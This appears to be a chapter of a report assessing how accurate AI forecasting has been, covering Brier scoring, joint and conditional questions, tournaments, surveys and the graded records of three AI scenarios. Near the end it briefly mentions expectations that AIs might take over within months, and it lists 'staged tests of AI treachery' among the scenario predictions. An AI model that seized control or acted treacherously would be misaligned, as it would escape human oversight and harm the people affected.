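Forecasting tournaments score people's probabilities once the answers are known, which scenario workshops rarely do. So they offer a better chance to learn how well people forecast when several things have to happen together. But organisers have mostly asked about one event at a time, and the main exceptions involve AI models or computer games.

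### Scoring a forecast

Organisers usually score yes-or-no questions with the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50 percent to every question.

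The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both possible answers, which doubles every score. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* defines the score this way when describing a series of American tournaments from 2011 to 2015, in which five university groups competed to predict hundreds of political and economic events. All Brier scores below use the single squared gap.

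### Joint and conditional questions

A *joint question* asks for the chance that two or more things all happen. A *conditional question* asks how likely one thing is if another happens. Let A be "AI can do most office work by 2030" and B be "American unemployment passes 10 percent by 2032". Suppose a forecaster gives A a 40 percent chance, and gives B a 30 percent chance if A happens and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. (The numbers are invented.) Out of 100 equally likely futures, she then expects the following:

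| | High unemployment | No high unemployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| AI can't | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Both things happen in 12 futures, which is 30 percent of the 40 in which A happens. In general, the chance of A and B equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, which here is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the forecaster also gave a 20 percent chance of both happening, she would be contradicting herself, and anyone could see this before 2032.

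The table also shows the error in forecasting AI and unemployment separately and then multiplying the two probabilities. Unemployment is high in 15 of the 100 futures, so this method gives a joint chance of 0.4 × 0.15, or 6 percent. This is half the correct figure because the method treats the two events as unrelated.

Conditional questions are hard to score. If AI can't do most office work by 2030, nobody will know what unemployment would have been if it could, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who said 30 percent was more accurate than one who said 90 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus therefore cancels a conditional question when its condition fails. An organiser who asks 50 questions whose conditions each have a 10 percent chance should expect to score only about five.

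Organisers can always score a joint question, but the score may be a poor test of forecasters' views on how the events are linked. Suppose two forecasters agree that event A has a 5 percent chance, but one puts the chance of B following A at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent. Their forecasts that both events will happen are then 4.5 and 0.5 percent. If A doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.002 and 0.00003, a small difference given how much they disagree about what would follow A.

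Even a correct answer to a conditional question may not tell a government what its decision would cause. Suppose countries mostly pass strict AI laws after serious accidents. If we learn that a country will pass such a law, we should then expect it to have had more accidents than most, even if the law prevents some. A minister considering the law needs to know what would happen if the government passed it without being prompted by an accident. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions about investment plans and treaties, and these questions are causal in the same way.

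### Joint questions about real events

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI models, is the most direct test of joint forecasting. It drew questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public data. Each set of 1,000 questions contained 500 about single events and 500 that combined two of them. For each combination, a model had to estimate the chances that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. Some pairs were nearly unrelated, such as a record for the American stock market and a Spanish victory in the football World Cup. Others were closely linked, such as a stock market record and a recession.

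For comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Both groups answered only single questions, from a sample of 200, because experts' time is expensive. The researchers calculated joint forecasts by multiplying each person's single forecasts, as if the events were always unrelated.

| Average Brier score | Single questions | Single and combination questions |
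|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| Public | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Best AI model | 0.122 | 0.130 |

People's scores improved when the combinations were included, but that doesn't mean they found combinations easier. Someone who knows nothing can give each of the four outcomes a 25 percent chance. One outcome happens, for a score of 0.5625, and three don't, for 0.0625 each. The average is about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a know-nothing answer to a single question. Combinations therefore lower the average score even if the forecaster has no extra skill. The best model's score rose instead, which is good evidence that the models of 2024 had trouble with combinations. (A different model was best in each column.)

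Karger and colleagues believe their calculation underestimates people's accuracy, because people asked directly about combinations of events could have accounted for the links between them. This is true only if people judge those links well. Analysts like those in Tversky and Kahneman's Poland experiment would do better by multiplying their single forecasts than by answering the joint question. The human scores in *ForecastBench* therefore measure how well people forecast single events, but not how well they would have forecast combinations.

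AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as competitive with human experts but finds that they still contradict themselves across related questions. For instance, a system might give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least five points than by at least one.

Yuan and colleagues took questions from *ForecastBench* and generated related ones for each, including its opposite, the alternative outcomes, and broader or narrower versions. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the answers and their reasoning together and revise the answers. The revisions cut measured contradictions by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

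When the researchers had an untrained model reconcile the contradictory answers, the contradictions disappeared but the Brier score got 4 percent worse. A forecast of 90 percent for an event and 10 percent against it is consistent, but still badly wrong if the event doesn't happen. The trained model improved the score by 9 percent when it could read the reasoning and by less than 3 percent when it couldn't, so the reasoning seems to help it decide which of two conflicting forecasts to trust. Yuan and colleagues did not test joint questions, so it is unclear whether current models are still unusually bad at them.

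### Games that researchers can replay

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, used computer games to study *counterfactual forecasts*, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Unlike history, a game can be rerun with one thing changed. Intelligence analysts rely on counterfactual forecasts whenever they draw lessons from a failure. At the programme's launch, IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that little research had measured the accuracy of such forecasts.

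Four teams competed in the first round, according to Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*. One consisted of 30 superforecasters, who answered 100 questions over about a year. Students of intelligence analysis served as the control group, and two research companies entered the other teams. The questions came from four simulations, including a pandemic and Civilization V, a strategy game about building competing empires, with the computer playing every side.

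In one Civilization game, the Inca became the strongest power. The forecasters had to say how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. Losing the river would directly weaken the city. But the superforecasters also considered that a weaker Inca might have provoked fewer attacks, because rivals would have gone after bigger threats. Every other empire could respond to the change in the reruns, so the right answer reflected the total effect.

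The superforecasters started with base rates. Before reading anything about the Inca, Ezra Karger, who later led the work on *ForecastBench*, used data from 50 practice games with six players each to work out how often an empire's population fell into each answer range. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, condensed a 57-page report on the game into about 200 words. They considered what difference the river would make only after these steps.

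Quartz credits the superforecasters with success on questions with several factors. IARPA reports that hundreds of people took part in the programme but gives no scores, so it is hard to judge how large the superforecasters' advantage was or whether it came from understanding the links between events.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports results from one of the companies' teams. Groups of three people spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about simpler games. They each drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed it and revised it. Widmer and colleagues compared ways of averaging the members' answers. The best way, which included people's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones, reduced the error score by only 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about what happened in the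 original game made the score worse by 0.0019. A difference that small is not much evidence that knowing what happened and knowing what would have happened are different skills.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested AI models in a similar way, using the free strategy game Freeciv. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave the models a written report and asked about later turns. For conditional questions, they copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as making a civilisation a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and played on. This design lets researchers score the causal questions that matter to a minister.

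All nine models that Lee and colleagues compared forecast the altered game more accurately, on average, when they knew about the change. The improvement was 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In a control test, however, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, forecast the altered game much less accurately than the ordinary one. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real change to a republic.

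Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the change of government and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but the model could not predict the consequences. Its score of 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always saying 50 percent.

Unexpected shocks hurt forecasts even on questions with no condition attached. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses the same game worlds, where a war or conquest can suddenly end a steady trend, and notes that models fail when they are too confident that past patterns will hold. In one analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, a model gave a low figure for each civilisation's treasury and put the chance of the treasury falling below it at only 10 percent. At the longest horizons, 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the treasuries did.

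In a small pilot, ten people did no better than chance. They answered 24 ordinary questions about two Freeciv worlds by spreading their probability over five ranges. Their combined forecast had an average error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly. The pilot is too small to generalise much from, but these forecasters failed on questions about a single quantity, such as how many cities a civilisation would have. Most of them probably didn't know the world they were forecasting.

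### Three years of forecasts about AI and other risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-known tournament to include AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part between June and October 2022. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

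By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the chances that participants had given to the outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concerned test scores, and the fourth concerned a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
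|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These questions are all about capability, so forecasters didn't have to predict what governments, firms or voters would do, yet they were still badly surprised. This complicates the pattern in past technology forecasts, where predictions about a technology were usually more accurate than predictions about its effects.

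The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Progress in both technologies depends on energy prices, subsidies and customers as well as engineering. The forecasters may have given too little weight to those other factors, or they may simply have misjudged the engineering.

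Across all 38 questions, the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median forecast did better and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

This result is awkward for critics of single-factor thinking, because somebody who expected AI to leap ahead while most other things stayed on course would have done well on these questions. But the questions covered only three years and were about matters such as weapons, energy and AI test scores, not how AI would change jobs or politics. More questions about the economy will have answers in 2030, including questions on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from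 software and information services.

The tournament also asked about human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is implicitly a joint forecast, because the catastrophe would require capable systems, dangerous behaviour and defences that fail. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of the long-term risks, so nobody can yet use it to decide whose reasoning to trust.

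The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts for forecasts repeatedly. This can show whether experts who raise their forecasts of capability also revise what they expect for jobs or adoption. The institute has also collected economic forecasts conditional on fast AI progress, which can be scored only if progress is fast. Graders will have to agree on what counts as fast.

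### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

A smaller survey covered both AI capability and society over the same year. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Half the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were much more bullish about AI than most of the public.

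The last column below divides the change that the median forecaster expected by the change that happened, so 100 percent is a perfect forecast.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
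| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Roughly 700–900% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. The two social questions had the largest errors, with one forecast too high and the other too low. But the revenue forecast was not much worse than the one for Cybench, which tests only what AI can do. The accuracy of the coding forecast also depends on the starting point. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best coding score to 71.7 percent. From that score, the median forecaster expected nearly twice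 the actual improvement.

Part of the revenue error came from old data. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The same expected growth from that figure would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, still more than a quarter too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, describes the same problem on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She predicted only about $17 billion in revenue but overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks. AI enthusiasts are usually accused of the opposite mistake, which is predicting test scores well but exaggerating how useful AI will be.

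The forecasters predicted too much change in public concern, whereas critics of single-factor scenarios would expect them to predict too little. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list of national worries within a year, but it hardly moved. A forecast that kept public concern fixed at 0.4 percent would have been much closer.

Four further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. A rating would rise only if a model became more dangerous and OpenAI said so. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 percent each time. The fourth question,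 about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

The weapons question combined two factors, so the low forecast could have come from misjudging either the models' capabilities or the company's willingness to report a higher risk. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters may have overestimated the company's reluctance, but that they mainly underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise.

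### The gap between 2047 and 2116

Surveys can also compare forecasts of AI capability with forecasts of its effects, although nobody can score the long-range answers yet. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues suggest that economic deployment explains the gap. If so, the gap is a rough forecast of how long society will take to adopt AI.

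The wording of the survey doesn't support that explanation. For both milestones, respondents were told to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anybody would adopt them. Labour counted as fully automated once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Because an occupation consists of tasks, machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Taken literally, the two questions should have received nearly the same answer.

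Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, despite the instructions, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of nurses, judges and priests, while "task" made them think of writing code. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, so the 69-year gap is poor evidence about the speed of deployment. A year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. If the gap measured a settled view of how slowly employers adopt technology, it probably wouldn't have shrunk by 35 years in one year.

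Sarma and colleagues report that smaller changes in wording, which leave the milestone the same, can also move the median by 10 to 15 years. As of early 2026, they still described this survey as the most recent large one of its kind. A future survey could measure expected deployment much better by asking a conditional question, such as how many years it would take most employers to use machines for a job once machines can do it.

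### Several factors or unfamiliar questions

People could do worse on questions with several factors because small errors compound. Suppose a scenario needs five steps, each with an 80 percent chance if the earlier steps have happened, and a forecaster puts each at 90 percent. She is only ten points too high on each step, but she gives the whole scenario a 59 percent chance when the right answer is 33 percent. She could make this mistake even if she fully understood how the steps were linked.

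People may also judge each event well but misjudge how the events are related. To test this, an organiser would have to ask the same people for the chance of event A, of event B given A, and of both, then check whether their direct forecasts of both were more or less accurate than those calculated from their other two answers. *ForecastBench* didn't do this with people, and FOCUS asked about games. The best evidence that combinations are especially hard to forecast therefore concerns AI models from 2024, which may have little in common with human forecasters or newer models.

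The evidence that unfamiliar questions cause large errors is stronger, because it includes questions with only one factor. Superforecasters gave an average chance of less than 10 percent to the results AI achieved on four capability tests. In the same tournament, simple trend rules matched or beat people on a wide range of questions. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters did worse on the real-world effects of AI partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That would also make those questions hard for someone who considered every relevant factor.

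Questions about AI and society tend to have several factors and little past data, so existing tournaments can't fully separate the two explanations. But their results suggest that telling forecasters to imagine more social change would not reliably help. It might have improved the AI Digest forecasts of revenue, since firms and consumers bought more AI than expected, but it would have made the forecasts of public concern even worse. Tetlock's scenario exercises similarly led people to give too much probability to too many futures.

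## How AI scenarios written since 2021 have fared

People who write AI scenarios have to predict capabilities, revenue, politics and hardware together, so their record can show which of these they get wrong. Three well-known scenarios are old enough to check in part: Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post from August 2021; Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024; and *AI 2027*, from April 2025. If the writers' main mistake was to assume that the rest of the world would stay fixed while AI improved, their capability forecasts should be more accurate than the rest, and most of their other errors should come from expecting too little change.

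### A blog post from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote his scenario more than a year before ChatGPT was released, taking each year up to 2026 in turn and asking what people would naturally do next with the technology they had. Collier (2026) went through the scenario with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write "notes to self" before answering, and then agents made of several models. All three arrived roughly when he said they would. He also correctly expected companies to earn enough in 2023 to cover training costs of more than $100 million.

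His largest miss was in politics, where he expected a flood of AI propaganda from 2024 onwards, along with censorship and partisan AIs, until Americans with different politics used separate internet services. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he added that hardly anyone outside the bot farms can measure how much AI propaganda there is. He did expect politics to change, but he extended a trend he saw in 2021, when many technology companies seemed to him to lean left and to moderate accordingly. The companies then moderated less, and some switched sides and supported Donald Trump.

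He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but new factories ran late and the shortage got worse. Other developments came sooner or went further than he predicted. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and there are now more than a billion. He expected the American fight with China over chip restrictions in 2024 and a strong AI player of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025. Both came in 2022. He predicted no self-driving cars, but robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

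In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) concludes that the technical forecasts held up and that the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Critics of single-factor thinking would expect this, but Nardo's list exaggerates the contrast. Nardo counts propaganda, a divided internet, censorship and political persuasion as four misses, although they all follow from one idea about how AI would change political communication. Nardo also places revenue among the "mostly technical" successes and leaves out chip controls, a political forecast that came true early.

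*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an independent grading, covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Forecasts are usually less accurate for later years, but the scenario's propaganda story also begins in 2024, so this change of subject may explain part of the decline.

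### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, makes many numerical predictions. In February 2026, the project graded those for 2025 by pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. If a number takes a year to rise as far as the scenario had it rising in six months, progress is running at 50 percent of the predicted pace. The overall figure was about 65 percent.

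That figure comes from averaging categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The project preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what AIs can do.

The table includes later figures from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and from the authors' second grading in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

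| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (coding), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
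| Leader's advantage over China, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one measure |
| China centralises its AI research | Mid-2026 | Not by December 2026 |

The coding score is worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72 percent when the scenario began. The predicted gain was 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Valuations, however, recovered. Lifland wrote in a comment on the AI blog Second Thoughts that by spring they were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026.

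One result in the February grading misled readers. It put the pace of "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, at only 17 percent. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that his team had mainly changed its mind about the starting point. Suppose the team had believed that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.5 times by the end of the year. It then learned that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. The gain was the 0.2 it had predicted, but measured from the old starting point there was no gain at all. (These figures are invented.)

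The close race among American companies is the best evidence in the table for the complaint about single-factor scenarios. AI 2027 gave one company a lead of several months, but at the start of 2026 the leaders were almost level. Its forecast of China's position was much better, though it expected too much political change when it predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

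An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 were too early or too unclear to judge. The tracker's maintainer saw almost the reverse of Nardo's pattern, with predictions about safety, security and governance coming true before those about capability. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI in the scenario could do the same. But finding flaws is a capability, and counting the example that way removes much of the pattern.

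### The moving date of takeoff

In *AI 2027*, takeoff begins with the full automation of coding at the start of 2027 and ends with superintelligence at the end of that year. These events are about 21 and 33 months after April 2025. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, they would come after about 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

This division assumes that the inputs to AI progress keep growing as before. The AI Futures Project, however, expected companies to add computing power and researchers more slowly in later years. When it set its mathematical model of AI progress to match the late-2027 start and then added these two slowdowns, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The start came about six months later and the end about a year later. The model left out AI's help in designing better chips, which would make the dates earlier.

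Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved the other way during 2026. He forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

| Date of forecast | Median date for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the first change mainly to coding agents, which had improved faster than they expected. By August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They still disagreed about what would come next. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's.

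In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

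A factor of 1.7 for overall progress implies a larger speedup in the work that AI affects. If half of all progress came from extra computing power that AI did nothing to speed up, AI would have to make the other half go 2.4 times as fast. But the estimate is uncertain and covers one company. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would add less than 30 percent to the pace of progress, and the five-month lead would probably disappear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic thought publishing it could help other developers go faster.

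Progress is well behind the scenario on a different measure, the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete with 80 percent reliability. In a model of progress at the scenario's speed, that length reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted six hours by then and thought in October that this looked about right. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) finds that task lengths double about every 3.6 months. The gap is more than four doublings, so closing it would take about 16 months at the current rate. These results come from publicly available models, and companies have stronger ones. Even so, forecasters with only these two measures could reasonably disagree about whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow.

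Lifland and colleagues put more weight on METR's assessment of Anthropic and now expect an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions. Paul Christiano thought AIs might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, while many others remained sceptical.

All these recent dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this had been unclear. Earlier supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about these, and some had assumed no intervention. In August they made the assumption of no deliberate slowdown explicit for everyone's forecasts. Readers who want to know when these AIs will arrive now have to estimate the political response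 themselves.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and the annual forecasts

A scorecard that outsiders published about two years after *Situational Awareness* divides the essay into eight main predictions. It rates three as on track: models that outperform college graduates at much office work, steady growth in computing power and algorithms, and an enormous rise in investment. Investment had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and an American government AI project remained open, and it was too early to grade two predictions about superintelligence.

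Aschenbrenner's one clear failure was predicting that models anyone can download would fall behind as American companies kept their best methods secret. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. A reader of the scorecard objected that investors clearly still believed in the leaders' advantage, and its author replied that leaders can stay ahead even if everyone else gets the same abilities a few months later. But the failure still matters for keeping those abilities from China altogether, which was why Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their secrets.

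In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The prediction was therefore about right for the two companies combined but too high for either alone.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has a longer record. Each edition since 2018 has made predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. These are separate forecasts, not parts of a scenario. The report sorts most of the earlier ones by subject. If a partly right prediction counts as half, it scored 75 percent on what companies would do and 63 percent on research, but only 38 percent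 on geopolitics.

The low score for geopolitics rests on only four predictions, and the authors scored 67 percent on six predictions about policy. Together, these ten political predictions score 55 percent, not far below the score for research. On this grouping, the 12 predictions about hardware and investment did worst, at 42 percent. Many of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China within a year. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

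### The politics of 2026

*AI 2027* predicted that public concern about AI would rise on a particular survey. The survey showed no rise, and this was the largest error found in the August grading of the scenario. The forecasters wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year before. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and that the survey deserved more trust than their impressions.

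One author suggested leaving public awareness out of the grade because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That may be true in the short run, but voters can affect the construction of data centres. In August, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Republicans and AI chief executives as "in full panic mode" over the public backlash against data centres. In November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the centres in nearly every case, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026).

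In *AI 2027*, public opposition takes the form of protests and poor poll ratings, not local votes against data centres, and Aschenbrenner's story hardly involves voters. Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that actual opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which may explain why a survey about AI missed them. Companies can often build elsewhere, so the votes don't yet show that opposition slows AI down.

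The federal government acted sooner than *AI 2027* suggested, though more mildly. In the scenario, officials don't join the leading company's oversight committee until October 2027. Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord only partly resembles the scenario, because an auditor has much less power than a committee that can stop a company from using its best AI.

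Aschenbrenner expected a national project, and in *AI 2027* the government works ever more closely with the leading company. Both scenarios correctly predicted that the state would take a strong interest in advanced AI, but neither predicted a legal fight between the Pentagon and a leading developer over how the armed forces could use its models. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that an appeals court let the designation stand in September, although another court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

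Kokotajlo's political forecasts from 2021 were mostly about propaganda and chips, and graders have found nothing in them that resembles these three events.

### Where the misses fall

The table sorts 35 predictions from the three scenarios whose outcomes were known by December 2026. A prediction counts as roughly right if the event happened within about a year of the predicted date or the predicted number was close. Predictions that follow from the same idea count as one. The year in brackets shows which scenario a prediction comes from: 2021 for *What 2026 looks like*, 2024 for *Situational Awareness* and 2025 for *AI 2027*.

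| Subject | Roughly right | Too much or too soon | Too little or too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | **7:** chatbots, then agents (2021); AI assistants by 2026 (2021); largest training run of 2024 (2021); better than graduates at office work (2024); pace of scaling (2024); impressive but unreliable agents (2025); help for makers of bioweapons (2025) | **2:** coding benchmark (2025); length of coding tasks (2025) | **3:** Diplomacy (2021); speeding up AI research (2025); finding software flaws (2025) |
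| Money and adoption | **5:** revenue covers training costs (2021); no clear effect on GDP yet (2021); $100 billion in revenue (2024); valuations (2025); coding agents succeed before personal assistants (2025) | **1:** assistants that play video games with users (2021) | **3:** chatbot users (2021); investment (2024); revenue (2025) |
| Politics, society and rivals | **3:** debate over chatbots' feelings (2021); staged tests of AI treachery (2021); gap to China (2025) | **4:** propaganda and a divided internet (2021); public concern (2025); Chinese centralisation (2025); company security (2025) | **4:** chip controls (2021); open models (2024); American rivals (2025); government oversight (2025) |
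| Other technologies | **1:** growth in computing power (2025) | **1:** end of the chip shortage (2021) | **1:** self-driving cars (2021) |

The writers missed 8 of 11 predictions about politics, society and rivals, compared with 5 of 12 about capability and 4 of 9 about money and adoption. This supports the complaint about single-factor thinking for politics, society and rivals, but not for firms and customers, whose behavior the writers predicted about as well as AI capability. However, the number of predictions is small. If politics and capability were equally hard to predict, a gap between them at least this large would still appear about one time in five.

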